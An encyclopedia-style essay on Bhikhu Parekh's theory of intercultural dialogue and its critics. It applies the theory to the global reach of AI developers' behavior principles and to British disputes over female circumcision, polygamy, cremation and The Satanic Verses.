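# Intercultural dialogue as a basis for global AI behavior principles

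## Why some theorists would replace a single standard of justification with dialogue

Intercultural dialogue is conversation in which members of different cultures let each other question their norms and may change them as a result. Some political theorists have proposed it as the source of common rules for people who do not share a religion, a history or an idea of what makes a good reason. They had multicultural states and relations between civilizations in mind, but the proposal could now also apply to AI, because a handful of companies write the principles that guide how their systems answer people in most countries.

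Bhikhu Parekh and Fred Dallmayr developed the proposal most fully. Parekh, a political philosopher and Labour peer, chaired the Commission on the Future of Multi-Ethnic Britain from 1998 to 2000, according to Oxford University Press' *Key thinker* profile. In *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000), he argued that cultural communities must arrive at the norms by which they live together through open and equal dialogue. Dallmayr, a German-born philosopher who taught at the University of Notre Dame, helped found comparative political theory, the study of political ideas across Western and non-Western traditions. He took his method from Hans-Georg Gadamer's theory of interpretation, which holds that people understand others from within their own tradition and revise that tradition as they do. Gadamer called this widening of view a fusion of horizons.

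### Public reason and the charge of parochialism

A justificatory ideal is a standard for what counts as a good reason when someone defends rules that bind everyone. The best-known liberal ideal is public reason, which the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *Political Liberalism* (1993). It requires common rules to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Suppose a legislature debates whether to close shops on Sundays. "Shop workers need one day a week that their employers cannot take from them" qualifies as a public reason because a citizen of any faith or none could accept it. "God commanded us to rest on that day" does not qualify, because even a genuine commandment gives no reason to a citizen who does not share the faith, and the law will bind her too. Rawls later let citizens offer religious reasons in public debate, so long as someone in due course supports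 the same rule with a public reason.

Rawls's account of public reason depends heavily on his idea of "reasonable" citizens, who see one another as free and equal and want fair terms of cooperation. He drew this idea from the public culture of constitutional democracies. According to the parochialism objection, public reason therefore belongs to one political culture and lacks authority where people do not share it. In *Cultural diversity and international political theory*, the international relations theorist Chris Brown (2000) made the objection more precise by distinguishing an argument's form from the framework in which it makes sense. The form can be impartial, favouring nobody by name, while the framework gives the advantage to the people who brought it. Brown saw traces of this in the British Foreign Office's 1997 mission statement, which promised, under the heading "Mutual Respect",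 to spread the values "which we demand for ourselves". He pointed out that demanding something for ourselves does not entitle us to demand it for others.

A defender of Rawls can reply that his later work addressed only societies that already have a liberal democratic culture. Parekh, in *Political theory and the multicultural society*, thought this retreat insufficient, because such societies also contain several cultures, and a theorist from one may rely on concepts that do not convince fellow citizens from the others. If Parekh is right, narrowing the audience reduces the objection but does not remove it.

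### Three responses to moral diversity

Parekh did not conclude from the parochialism objection that no culture can judge another. In *Non-ethnocentric universalism* (1999), he sorted Western thinking about moral diversity into three responses, which he called relativism, monism and minimum universalism, and he was dissatisfied with all of them.

Relativists hold that each society's moral beliefs grow out of its own history, traditions, geography and view of the world. They think no objective criteria exist for judging these beliefs, and that even if some did, our upbringing would keep us from finding them. When societies agree on a value, relativists attribute it to coincidence. According to Dunne and Wheeler's *Introduction* to the volume containing Parekh's essay, his main objection is that relativism leaves us with no means of judging any society's practices. He had another objection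 to Herder and other thinkers who treated each culture as a self-contained whole, and it also applies to many relativists. Parekh argued that their view cannot explain how cultures change, why their own members criticize them, or how people from different cultures talk to one another, all of which plainly happen.

Monism is the view that one way of life is the highest or truly human one, and that reason can discover it. Parekh's history of the idea, which Kolodziejczyk summarizes in a review of *Rethinking Multiculturalism*, runs from Plato and Aristotle through Augustine and Aquinas to John Locke and John Stuart Mill, whose confidence in Western institutions lent support to empire. Monism assumes a human nature that we can find by stripping culture away. Parekh denied that this is possible. In a short essay on cultural pluralism, he argued that people can criticize their culture or exchange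 it for another, but cannot stand outside culture altogether. He added that human capacities and values conflict, so no single way of life could combine them all without loss. He credited monism with much rigorous inquiry. But a person who already has the one truth needs dialogue only to correct other people's errors.

Minimum universalism is the most attractive of the three, and Parekh thought so too. Its adherents accept that people can live morally in many different ways, and hold that a small body of universally valid values still allows us to judge those ways of life. Parekh placed H. L. A. Hart, Michael Walzer, Rawls, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum here. Dunne and Wheeler list his objections:

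- The minimum rests on an account of human nature, which brings it dangerously close to monism.
- It is doubtful that the world agrees on prohibiting even the cruellest practices.
- The universal principles turn out too abstract or too weak to support judgments across cultures.

The second objection looks the weakest. In the same volume Jack Donnelly, a scholar of human rights, pointed to a broad consensus among states on the rights listed in the main international declarations and covenants. Dunne and Wheeler cite Amnesty International's 1997 count, in which 123 of the world's 185 states routinely practised torture. That count shows how badly states behave, but it is weaker evidence about their norms, because governments that torture usually deny it, and they would have little reason to if they thought torture acceptable. The third objection is stronger. Nearly everyone can agree to "respect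 human dignity", but that agreement settles very little when two cultures disagree about what dignity requires of a daughter or a blasphemer.

Parekh's own position, pluralist universalism, is that some values hold for all people, but that we should find them through dialogue and let each culture realize them in its own way. His candidates were human worth and dignity, human well-being or fundamental interests, and equality. In a passage that Kolodziejczyk quotes, he proposed to identify values that every society could live by, that any good life needs, and that people can defend with "compelling reasons", and then to build worldwide agreement on them. This may not be far from minimum universalism. In a hostile review, *The Politics of Piety*, Balakrishnan mocked Parekh for touring the great philosophers in order to find each of them too far to one side of a comfortable middle ground. The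 mockery has a point, since Parekh listed values before the dialogue that was supposed to produce them. His best defence is that the list is a proposal from which others may remove values, but this holds only if the participants in some dialogue actually get the power to remove them.

### Parekh's dilemma for liberals

The objection to minimum universalism is stronger when the minimum comes from liberals. According to Parekh, some liberal writers judge non-liberal ways of life against a full liberal vision and condemn those that fall short, an approach he dismissed as circular. Others reduce liberal principles to a minimum and tolerate other cultures only if they accept it. Parekh argued that this second group faces a dilemma. If the minimum is distinctively liberal and cannot be shown to bind everyone, liberals cannot demand it of non-liberals without violating their moral autonomy, which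 liberals claim to respect. If it does bind everyone, it is liberal only in the sense that liberals happened to notice it first.

A liberal can readily accept the second horn of the dilemma, because if the ban on slavery binds everyone, it doesn't matter whether it is called liberal. Parekh would agree about the ban, but he objected to how the burden of proof was distributed. When liberals describe a whole society as liberal, non-liberals have to defend their principles to their opponents' satisfaction, while liberals largely excuse themselves from the same test. He proposed separating two minimums. A society should insist on the universal minimum in all circumstances. It may also insist on a liberal minimum, provided that this does not violate the universal one and is central to the society's self-understanding and inherited character. This permission anticipates what he called operative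 public values, the values a society already lives by in its constitution, laws and civic norms.

Liberals have a better reply, which is that Parekh faces the same dilemma. He wanted a dialogue between equals. If the rule that all participants count as equals is a liberal rule, he cannot demand it of a community that ranks elders above the young or men above women. If it binds everyone, at least one norm holds before any dialogue begins. Parekh seems to have accepted the second option, since he wrote of ethical norms that dialogue presupposes as well as norms that it generates. That concession means dialogue still needs standards of justification, and the choice is between fixing many of them in advance and fixing few. Kolodziejczyk adds that the dialogue in Parekh's book, though open in principle, takes place mainly within and across the liberal tradition.

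### Why it matters who takes part

To keep the powerful from writing rules in their own favour, Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows their own sex, class, religion or culture. Nobody there would favour Christians over Muslims, since anyone might turn out to be a Muslim once the veil lifts. In *Intercultural Public Intellectual Engagement*, the sociologist Tariq Modood (2017) argues that reasoners who have lost everything that distinguishes them are identical, so one could reason for all of them and debate would add nothing to the result. Modood notes that Rawls later moved away from the veil, so the comparison applies to his most famous method, not his later position.

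In dialogue as Modood describes it, by contrast, participants bring their identities with them and often come because of a grievance about how others treat those identities. He gives three reasons for preferring dialogue. First, the parties need to understand one another across cultures before they can redesign a public space that so far reflects only the dominant culture. Second, the outcome is open, in that different parties would have reached a different one. Third, the talking itself can build trust and a sense of belonging together, which a correct answer from a lone philosopher would not.

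Suppose a town has to write rules for its new cemetery. Behind the veil, a reasoner who might belong to any faith would probably choose equal access and freedom to follow one's own rites. In an actual meeting, Muslim residents explain that they want burial within a day of death, and Hindu residents ask for somewhere to cremate. Rawls allows the reasoner behind the veil to know such general facts about the town, but somebody has to supply them, and an outsider who knows about a ritual does not by that alone know how much a family would mind a week's delay. If no Hindu comes to the meeting, the rules may well leave out cremation.

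The last point also counts against dialogue. If the outcome depends on who takes part, then whoever chooses the participants has some control over it, a problem that doesn't arise behind the veil of ignorance. Real participants also start from unequal positions. Modood acknowledges that such dialogues begin from the majority's position, because minorities are mostly trying to persuade the majority and must appeal to values it already holds.

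### One document for many countries

Behavior principles are a developer's written account of how its AI system should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents cover obvious dangers, like help with weapons, and also matters on which cultures differ, such as how to discuss religion, when to defer to a user's choices, and what counts as a balanced answer about politics.

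Developers use these documents to shape the system during training. In one method, people write example answers or compare pairs of answers, using the document as a guide, and training pushes the system towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI described this use when it published the first Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic's researchers introduced another method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the researchers use many thousands of these judgments for further training. Both methods turn the principles into tendencies of the trained system, so it no longer needs to look them up.

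A single document of behavior principles can affect people in many countries because training a large model is expensive, so a developer trains one and serves it widely. Local law and the instructions of businesses that build on the model can change its behavior in some places, but its defaults are otherwise the same. A woman in Karachi and a woman in Copenhagen might each ask whether to marry against their parents' wishes. If the document puts an adult's own choice first, both answers will lean the same way, even though neither country's legislature voted on that priority.

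Parekh's dilemma concerned societies, and applying it to AI developers is an inference he did not draw. If the inference holds, the dilemma may be more serious for a developer than for a state. Parekh allowed a society to insist on distinctively liberal values where these are central to its own history, but the users of a global product have no common history for a developer to appeal to. However, a behavior document does not have the force of law. Its author cannot imprison anyone, and a user who dislikes the answers can try a different product, at least while the alternatives differ. This weakens the parallel but does not remove it, since the few leading developers could easily share the same assumptions.

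A developer that took the parochialism objection seriously might turn to dialogue. The term can mean anything from years of negotiation to an afternoon's survey, and five questions help distinguish one kind from another.

1. Who convenes? The convener calls the dialogue, pays for it, invites the participants and sets the questions, and can do much to settle the result before anyone speaks.
2. Who speaks, and for whom? A bishop, a government delegate and a randomly chosen citizen all may claim to represent a culture, and some of its members will reject each claim.
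3. What is open to revision? If only the minority's practice is up for discussion, the meeting is closer to a hearing.
4. How is a decision reached? Participants may agree, perhaps for different reasons, or they may vote, or the convener may listen and then decide alone. Where talk fails and a decision cannot wait, some fallback rule has to settle the matter, and somebody has to have chosen that rule.
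5. How long does it take? Trust between communities can take a generation to build, while a developer may revise its principles several times in a year.

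## Parekh's procedure applied to disputed practices in Britain

In a chapter of *Rethinking Multiculturalism* on intercultural evaluation, Parekh described how a society should decide whether to tolerate a minority practice that many of its members object to. Most of his cases came from Britain and other Western countries. Some Hindus wanted to cremate their dead on open pyres, Jews and Muslims slaughtered animals without stunning them first, and many Asian parents arranged their children's marriages. The two hardest cases were female circumcision and polygamy.

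### Why the argument starts from a society's own values

It would be convenient to have one principle that sorts acceptable practices from unacceptable ones. Kulenović (2005), in *Iskrivljena logika međukulturalnoga vrednovanja*, a critique of Parekh in the Croatian journal *Politička misao*, goes through four candidates that Parekh considered and found wanting:

- Universal human rights cover too little. Many countries ban polygamy, for instance, but Parekh did not think anyone could reduce the case against it to a violation of human rights.
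- A society's shared values may include slavery, racism or caste. Liberal societies also have many conservative and deeply religious citizens who do not share liberal values. And a practice becomes controversial precisely because it departs from what most people accept, so pointing to what they accept settles nothing.
- John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits whatever does not directly harm others, works well for physical injury. It gives little help with incest, polygamy or arranged marriage.
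- Consensus through dialogue, as Iris Marion Young and Amy Gutmann defended it, comes closest to Parekh's own view. He thought its defenders stated it too abstractly, as if people could judge a practice outside any particular society.

Kulenović agrees that no single principle settles every case, but points out that a principle may still settle some. If the harm principle can decide a case of physical injury, it should not be put aside just because it doesn't help with arranged marriage. This matters for female circumcision.

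Parekh turned instead to the society's operative public values, which are found in its constitution, laws and civic norms. Most civic norms are not written into law, and his examples are everyday ones. New immigrants to Israel from North Africa reportedly haggled with bus drivers over the fare, and a Pakistani professor visiting a British university had to learn that he could not ask his students to do his weekly shopping.

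According to *Citizenship and the accommodation of cultural minorities* (Chung, 2013), Parekh considered these values an acceptable place to begin a public debate because people's first judgments about an unfamiliar practice rest on them. He did not regard them as sacred, so a value changes if the dialogue leads to agreement that it should.

However, a constitution and a rule about bus fares are very different things to put under one heading. Kulenović objects that liberal constitutions developed largely to settle religious, class and ethnic conflicts without violence, and that they protect people of every culture. Describing basic rights as the majority's values encourages a minority to bargain over them, as it might over table manners. Parekh could correctly reply that a right may protect everyone and still need revision, but the objection shows that the levels need different treatment.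 A university can relax its etiquette with little risk, whereas weakening the right to bodily integrity would first endanger the minority's own children.

### How a dispute should run

Parekh's procedure has five steps.

1. Citizens compare the practice with the operative public values. If it does not offend them, society should allow it.
2. If it does offend them, the minority's spokesmen defend it. They can argue that their culture requires the practice, so that a ban would force members to break an obligation. They can argue that it is central to a way of life that would not survive without it. Or they can step outside their culture and appeal to values that the wider society already holds or could come to accept.
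3. The majority replies. It may say that no culture can certify its own practices, and that a way of life which depends on an intolerable practice ought to change. It must also defend the public values that the practice offends, since the minority is challenging those too.
4. The parties look for an outcome that both can accept. The minority may give up or reform the practice, the society may change its laws or norms, or they may find a compromise.
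5. If they cannot agree, the operative public values of the wider society prevail. This is Parekh's fallback rule.

Parekh called the dialogue "bifocal" because it examines both the practice and the values by which the majority condemns it. If it examined only the practice, the majority would just be hearing the minority's defence. Britain's law on crash helmets is a simple case in which the majority gave way. Helmets became compulsory for motorcyclists in 1973, and Parliament exempted turban-wearing Sikhs in 1976. Parliament still valued road safety but decided it could accept an exception.

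Parekh gave three reasons for the fallback rule, and they are not equally good:

- Operative public values are so deeply embedded in a society's institutions and practices that nobody could change them radically without considerable moral and social disorientation. This is a fair reason to be careful about redefining marriage, but it has little force against a narrow exemption like the one for Sikh motorcyclists.
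- When the two sets of values are incompatible, the majority has no duty to sacrifice its way of life for the minority's sake. The minority could say exactly the same thing. To break the tie, Parekh needs a further reason, such as numbers or having lived in the country first.
- Immigrants do not fully know the society's way of life, and should therefore defer to the majority on controversial matters. At most this applies to recent arrivals. A British-born granddaughter of immigrants knows the country as well as anyone.

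Kulenović finds little concern for minorities in any of these reasons, and thinks the advice to immigrants sounds more like an argument for assimilation than for multiculturalism. Kulenović seems right about the advice. The other two reasons support having some rule that favours existing law while people continue to argue, but they give less support to the idea that the rule's results are fair.

### Female circumcision

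Female circumcision, which the World Health Organization calls female genital mutilation, is the cutting or removal of a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Parliament made it a crime in 1985. The practice therefore offends public values that are written into British law, and its defenders have to give their reasons.

They might first appeal to the authority of their culture. Parekh held that a religious or cultural command is always a reason to allow a practice but never a conclusive one, and he doubted that any command required female circumcision. The Quran does not mention it, and the hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, mention it only occasionally and unclearly. Kulenović dislikes this part of the argument because it suggests that cutting girls would be more acceptable if a verse endorsed it. He notes that the Book of Exodus has rules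 for selling one's daughter into slavery, and that nobody owes a fundamentalist a debate about legalizing this. Parekh could reply that he never thought scripture could settle the matter. But if a clear verse would not have saved the practice, looking for one does not affect the result.

The spokesmen might argue next that the practice holds their community together, perhaps because an uncircumcised daughter could not find a husband within it. Where this is true, the exclusion seriously harms the daughter, but the community imposes it and could end it. Most of the world's Muslims do not circumcise girls, so the practice can hardly be essential to Muslim life in general. If a narrower way of life depends on it, Parekh's majority may reply that this way of life should change.

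An appeal to shared values would put more pressure on the majority. British law lets parents have infant sons circumcised for religious reasons, and a spokesman could reasonably ask why daughters are different. The majority can answer that the operation on girls usually does far more damage and has no medical benefit. That answer is good for the severe forms but harder to give for the mildest, and a majority that took the bifocal requirement seriously would have to reconsider what it permits for boys.

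Chung reports that Parekh gave arguments for and against the circumcision of children and concluded that society should ban it, in part because the practice offends basic moral and universal values as well as operative public values. The majority's moral reply therefore settles the case without the fallback rule. That reply depends largely on the victim's age, since a child cannot consent to an injury that she will have for life.

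Applying the harm principle would have led to this conclusion in one step, as Kulenović's earlier point implies. Parekh's longer procedure might still be worthwhile because it can persuade parents. Families could evade the ban by taking their daughters out of the country, so in 2003 Parliament extended the offence to operations carried out abroad. Parents who have heard the reasons for the ban and accept them don't need the police to stop them from making that trip.

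### Pluralist universalism

To judge female circumcision by universal values, Parekh has to say where those values come from. His pluralist universalism starts by considering human beings at three levels: as members of one species, as members of a cultural community, and as individuals who can reflect. He thought common capacities and needs would help people agree through dialogue on the three values he had proposed. Dignity rules out cruelty and humiliation, well-being rules out practices that seriously damage health or safety, and equality rules out treating some people's worth or interests as less important than others'.

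Chung explains that Parekh thought no way of life could combine all human values, so he expected each culture to learn from others about the values it had neglected. Parekh also gave cultures wide latitude to interpret the values they share. He wrote that dignity forbids degrading people, but that what counts as degrading depends on the culture. As a harmless example, a student might regard doing the visiting professor's shopping as a mark of trust at one university and as an insult at another.

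This freedom to interpret values causes trouble in more serious cases. If each culture decides what counts as cruelty, a community that circumcises its daughters in the belief that this is kind has not violated the prohibition on cruelty. Kulenović calls the position theoretically very problematic, though he accepts that Parekh would put human dignity before any cultural norm. Parekh must therefore believe that some interpretations of a value are wrong regardless of who holds them, but he gave no general method for identifying them.

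Parekh did have good reason not to fall back on relativism. Shorten (2022), in *Multiculturalism*, observes that criticizing another culture's practice can be a way of respecting its members, because the critic takes their beliefs seriously enough to argue with them. Universal values also protect the procedure from an objection that Parekh himself had made to shared values. A slave society has operative public values too, and if these always prevailed, a slave could never win an argument against slavery. Universal values give the slave grounds to challenge them.

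Parekh thought India should ban sati, the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre, because it implies that women are inferior, devalues human life, terrifies newly married women and deprives children of a parent. In a comment that Kulenović quotes, the philosopher Jay Budziszewski complained that Parekh was judging the practice by English operative values, as if India were still a colony. The complaint fails because India's constitution guarantees equality between the sexes, and its parliament passed its own law against sati in 1987. But if India had no such law, Parekh would have to rely on universal values alone and show that they are not just English values.

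Parekh proposed a looser form of enforcement between countries than law. Kolodziejczyk quotes his hope that agreement on a few values would gather momentum and lead to agreement on more demanding ones. Until then, Parekh relied on cultures questioning each other and on world opinion backed by economic pressure.

### Polygamy

Polygamy is a better test of the procedure than female circumcision because everyone involved may be a consenting adult. In Britain the argument mostly concerns Muslim men who want more than one wife. Marrying again while still married is the crime of bigamy under British law, although the law recognizes some polygamous marriages from abroad for certain purposes. The Conversation's *It's women who suffer from a lack of recognition of polygamous marriage* describes a 2012 case about the child of a British resident and his third wife. The decision to refuse the child entry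 treated discouraging such marriages, for the sake of morals and gender equality, as a legitimate aim.

The argument from cultural authority is weak for polygamy. Islamic law traditionally lets a man marry up to four wives if he treats them equally, but it does not oblige him to marry more than one. A ban therefore forces no one to neglect a religious duty, whereas a Sikh who had to remove his turban would be breaking one. Polygamy is also not obviously central to Muslim life. Most Muslim marriages are monogamous, and Tunisia remained a Muslim country after it abolished polygamy in 1956.

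The minority can do much better by appealing to values that the British majority already holds. Adults in Britain may live with whomever they like. A married man who has children with a second woman commits no crime unless he marries her. If she wants to be his wife and his first wife agrees, a majority that cares about free choice has to explain why the law should override the choices of three adults and deny one of them the protection of marriage.

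Parekh decided against polygamy, as most of the liberals he criticized would have done. According to Chung, he expected the dialogue to keep returning to what he called the "principle of the equality of the sexes", which polygamy violates because a husband may take several wives but a wife may not take several husbands.

Defenders of polygamy could respond by offering to extend the right to women. That would remove the formal inequality, so the majority would have to argue about effects, such as pressure on first wives to agree, or children who see less of their father. Whether polygamy has these effects is partly a question of evidence. The article in The Conversation argues that monogamy does not guarantee equality either, and that the real problem is patriarchal behavior, which can occur in any marriage. The majority might answer that polygamy makes such behavior more likely. If neither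 side could persuade the other, Parekh's fallback rule would preserve monogamy, which is deeply embedded in British rules on pensions, inheritance and immigration.

So the justification for this decision is less secure than it was for female circumcision. George Crowder, a political theorist whom Chung cites, argues that gender equality came from a distinctively liberal outlook, and that anyone who lets it override a sexist practice has sided with liberalism. Parekh could treat gender equality as part of the equality that holds for everyone, but then he needs an argument for traditionalists that does not already assume liberal views of marriage. He could instead treat it as one of Britain's operative public values, which is much easier to establish, but then he has shown traditionalists only what the British believe.

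### Barry's objection that the majority decides anyway

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British philosopher Brian Barry defended common laws for all citizens and rejected special rights for cultural groups. He objects that under an approach like Parekh's, the majority's values still determine the outcome. The steps of the procedure largely support his objection. The majority's values determine which practices need a defence, the minority does best when it argues in the majority's terms, and the majority's values prevail if the argument fails. Chung calls this a no-win situation, in which the majority can fully understand the minority's reasons, remain unconvinced, and get its way.

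Parekh replies that the values themselves are open to challenge. In a 2002 answer to Barry, he also insisted that universal principles exist, so a majority can be wrong by a standard it did not invent. In *Identity dialogues*, Modood (2025) defends starting from the majority's position. Minorities often persuade people by showing that they want what the majority has wanted for itself at various points, and sometimes they try to modify the public values as well. Accusing a majority of double standards can embarrass it into changing its rules without adopting new values. French Muslims made this accusation when they pointed out that state schools had never objected to pupils wearing a rosary on a chain, and British Muslims made it over blasphemy law during the dispute about Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses*.

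Cases in which the minority changes a value are harder to find. Parekh favoured letting Hindus scatter ashes in rivers and use open pyres, and letting Jews and Muslims continue ritual slaughter, but he did so because he found that these practices did not offend Britain's operative public values. Kulenović doubts that this is consistent, because most people care far more about the treatment of the dead than about behavior on buses. If bus manners count as public values, funerals must count too. He also argues that a controversial practice offends public values by definition, since otherwise people would not argue about it.

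Davender Ghai, a Hindu from Newcastle, later asked the city council for a site where he could be cremated on an open-air pyre. In 2010 the Court of Appeal found that existing law allowed cremation in a structure partly open to the sky. Ghai won without anyone having to revise a public value, because the judges took a broad view of what counts as a building.

Reviewing Parekh's work in New Left Review, Balakrishnan notes that Parekh sided with immigrant communities on scarves, turbans, funerals and religious schools, but readily appealed to universal moral norms on rules about the position of women. A liberal could endorse nearly all of these verdicts. This makes it harder to see what the dialogue added to them, though it does not mean they are wrong.

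Barry's own approach has the same difficulty, since a parliamentary majority would write his common laws. The two men also disagreed less in practice than their theories suggest, and Chung finds notable similarities in how they handled particular controversies. Barry's objection is strongest against the fallback rule and weaker against the earlier steps, where a minority that argues well may win an exemption, as the Sikhs did.

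Barry also worried that some groups act against the interests of some of their own members. Parekh wrote of dialogue with a minority's representatives, who are often older men with a stake in the practice under discussion. He knew that communities disagree internally, and wrote in *What is multiculturalism?*, an essay in the magazine *Seminar*, that "every culture is internally plural and differentiated". Yet his five steps do not require that the wives in a dispute over polygamy, or women who were circumcised as girls, speak for themselves. Adding that requirement would improve the procedure.

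### Kulenović on the missing arbiter

Kulenović argues more generally that once a dialogue has begun, some principle or set of principles must be able to ultimately settle it, and that Parekh never supplied a convincing one. Operative public values are too broad and favour the majority. The importance of culture in people's lives is a good reason to listen to a minority, but it cannot justify a practice that harms some of its members. Parekh's procedure provides no way to tell whether the majority is making a sound judgment or expressing a prejudice when it calls a practice "morally unacceptable" or "too offensive".

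In Kulenović's reading, Parekh used operative public values to choose which practices to discuss, then decided the cases with principles he had earlier rejected. In the clearest example, funeral pyres, Parekh accepted public health as a reason for restrictions but dismissed aesthetic objections as matters of taste. Most people would agree about the health risk. But the law also regulates taste, for instance by forbidding sex in public, and Parekh did not explain why visual offence matters there but not at a cremation. Kulenović concludes that minorities might do better to appeal to human rights or the harm principle than to have their practices judged by the majority's values.

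Parekh would probably reject the demand for a final arbiter, since he had denied from the start that any single principle could evaluate all practices. His position is reasonable, because judges weigh competing considerations every day without a formula, and few people conclude that courts cannot settle disputes. However, his account lacks an institution more than it lacks a principle. A court's judgment is more than one person's opinion because judges must publish their reasons, a different court can hear an appeal, and everybody knows in advance who will decide. Parekh's procedure does not specify who judges whether the minority's case was compelling, or when the discussion is over. Kolodziejczyk similarly complains that the book does not show how to translate cultural difference into law and administration.

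Parekh did name some conditions for dialogue, which Chung lists as freedom of expression, basic ethical norms, equal rights, accountable authority, empowered citizens, and an education that encourages curiosity about other cultures. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that these are simply the main features of a liberal democracy, which brings back the dilemma that Parekh had posed for liberals. The conditions are also hard to meet, since a community that has just lost an argument about its marriages may not feel very empowered in the next dialogue.

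### What Parekh conceded in 2023

Schuster, a critic whom Chung discusses, argued that people who follow a banned practice will always remain unconvinced by the reasons for the ban, and will eventually ask why they should keep talking. "Always" is too strong, since communities do abandon practices, sometimes because their own members campaign against them. But repeated defeat is a serious worry. Chung adds that a minority that stops taking part in the dialogue may also withdraw from the wider society, which is the opposite of what Parekh wanted.

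Parekh partly addressed such criticisms in a conversation held in June 2023 and published in the journal *Ethnicities* as *Multicultural conversations* (Modood, Parekh and colleagues, 2024). Looking back at *Rethinking Multiculturalism*, he said he would not reject any of its views, though he would now put some of them in a mildly less universalist way. He still considered dialogue central to resolving differences, but said that "dialogue does not always work". In some cases, he said, it needs appropriate conditions and institutional structures, and never starts without them. He admitted that he had not emphasized this enough.

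In the same conversation, Varun Uberoi, a political theorist at Loughborough University, pointed out that intercultural dialogue presupposes that groups are not hostile to one another and are willing to engage sympathetically. Dialogue may well increase trust between communities, but on this view they need some trust first, and somebody has to build it by other means.

Parekh's qualification explains why a dialogue may fail to begin, but not what to do when one begins in good conditions, goes on for years and leaves both sides sincerely unpersuaded. An argument over polygamy between consenting adults could easily end this way. For such cases, Parekh still had only the fallback rule and the reasons he gave for it in 2000.

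## The dispute over The Satanic Verses

Parekh had seen an intercultural dialogue begin badly eleven years before he published his five steps. British Muslims demanded action against Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, and Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called for Rushdie's death before the two sides had held a serious conversation.

### From publication to the fatwa

Salman Rushdie, a British novelist born into a Muslim family in Bombay, published *The Satanic Verses* in September 1988. In two of its chapters, a character dreams about a prophet called Mahound, an insulting medieval Christian name for Muhammad. Twelve prostitutes take the names of the prophet's wives to attract customers. Rushdie maintained that the book was about migration and divided selves rather than Islam. *The Salman Rushdie Controversy, Religious Plurality and Established Religion in England* (Weller,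 1996) quotes a convert to Islam who compared these scenes to presenting the Virgin Mary as a whore.

Muslim organizations began with letters, petitions and lobbying, which achieved very little. On 2 December 1988, protesters at a march of 7,000 people in Bolton burned a copy of the novel, and the media ignored it. Three weeks later the Attorney General said that nobody could take legal action against the publisher. When protesters in Bradford burned another copy on 14 January 1989, they told the media in advance. Many people who had never heard of the complaint saw a burning book on the news and thought of the Nazis. The protesters had learned that the public noticed them only when they did something alarming, and this lesson prepared them poorly for dialogue.

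On 14 February Ayatollah Khomeini issued a fatwa, or religious opinion, calling on Muslims to kill Rushdie and any publisher who knew the book's contents. Rushdie went into hiding the next day. On 18 February he said he regretted the distress the book had caused sincere Muslims, and Khomeini replied that even repentance would not save him. From then on, neither side could easily make a concession. A Muslim who asked for an apology seemed to be asking on Khomeini's behalf, and an apology from Rushdie would have looked like an attempt to save his life.

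### What protesters and defenders asked for

McKinnon, in *Issues in Political Theory*, distinguishes three complaints among the protesters: that Rushdie deserved punishment as an apostate, that the novel blasphemed against Islam, and that it libelled Muslims as a community. The proposed remedies also varied. Hesham El-Essawy, who chaired the Islamic Society for the Promotion of Religious Tolerance, asked for a printed note correcting the book's account of Islamic history. The Bradford Council for Mosques wanted the publisher to withdraw the book and apologize. Marchers in London on 27 May wanted Penguin to destroy every copy and wanted the blasphemy law to cover Islam.

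McKinnon also says that British Muslims overwhelmingly rejected the fatwa, which probably overstates their opposition. Weller cites a Harris poll from October 1989 in which almost 30 percent of Muslim respondents supported the fatwa, rising to 45 percent of those under twenty. Four out of five wanted some action against Rushdie.

Rushdie said in his defence, "If you don't want to read a book, you don't have to read it." That is a good answer to someone who objects to coming across offensive material, but a weaker one to someone who feels demeaned in front of the neighbours, because a libel can damage people who never read it. Weller reports that white youths took up "Rushdie" as a racial taunt. Time's *Hunted by An Angry Faith* quotes the novelist Anthony Burgess, who argued that what a secular society thinks of Muhammad is "its own affair". But the protesters in Bradford belonged to that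 society too, and were trying to help decide what it should publish.

El-Essawy's note might have been a workable compromise. By his account, he suggested it to Rushdie when they met on a train in early February, but Rushdie refused to apologize and threatened to fetch the guard. Bradford's public library tried something similar. It kept the novel available on request and added a sticker in which it described the book as a work of imagination, expressed regret for the offence to Muslims and explained that a library in a free society must let readers judge for themselves. The sticker did not end the protests in Bradford, and by the time of the fatwa a printed note would have satisfied few of the marchers.

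### Parekh's article and the workshops

Parekh, who came from a Hindu family in Gujarat, was then deputy chairman of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. He published "Between holy text and moral void" in *New Statesman and Society* on 24 March 1989, five weeks after the fatwa. He described immigrants as torn between cynicism and a retreat to "the familiar certainties of the past", and he thought Rushdie was torn in the same way (quoted in Lowry's summary of the article, *Between holy text and moral void*, 2007).

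Parekh defended Rushdie's right to explore this conflict in fiction, and accepted that a legitimate literary inquiry may cause offence. But he thought it "a pity" that Rushdie had spent months dismissing the protests. In his view, because Rushdie had written about Muslims, he had "an obligation to understand their feelings, to explain his position" and to try to win them over. Parekh also argued that religion calls for particular sensitivity, and that the protesters felt lonely and without friends. He ended by asking the protesters to "leave Rushdie alone to ponder over it in peace and security".

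Lowry finds Parekh's position contradictory, since Parekh criticized Rushdie for not answering Muslims and then told Muslims to leave Rushdie alone. The two views are consistent if Rushdie's obligation was moral, because a person can owe an explanation that nobody may force him to give. After 14 February, the threat of force was the more urgent concern.

Parekh's position is harder to defend as a proposal for law. McKinnon treats him as the best-known defender of a law against communal libel, which would protect a community's reputation much as ordinary libel law protects an individual's. The argument for it is that people's standing depends partly on what others think of their group, and that members of a small, unpopular minority cannot easily restore that standing through their own writing. Applying such a law to *The Satanic Verses* would be awkward. Someone would have to sue on the community's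 behalf, and because truth is a defence to libel, a court might have to rule on events in seventh-century Arabia, or on whether a dream in a novel counts as a factual claim.

Barry, in *Culture and Equality*, rejected special rights of this kind. By that reasoning, Muslims may condemn Rushdie's novel, boycott it and publish replies, as Christians may when a comedian mocks the Gospels, but they have no right to restrict it because it hurts them. A defender of Barry could add that people often first learn to doubt an authority through ridicule, so a law against insulting a religion would mainly protect its clergy.

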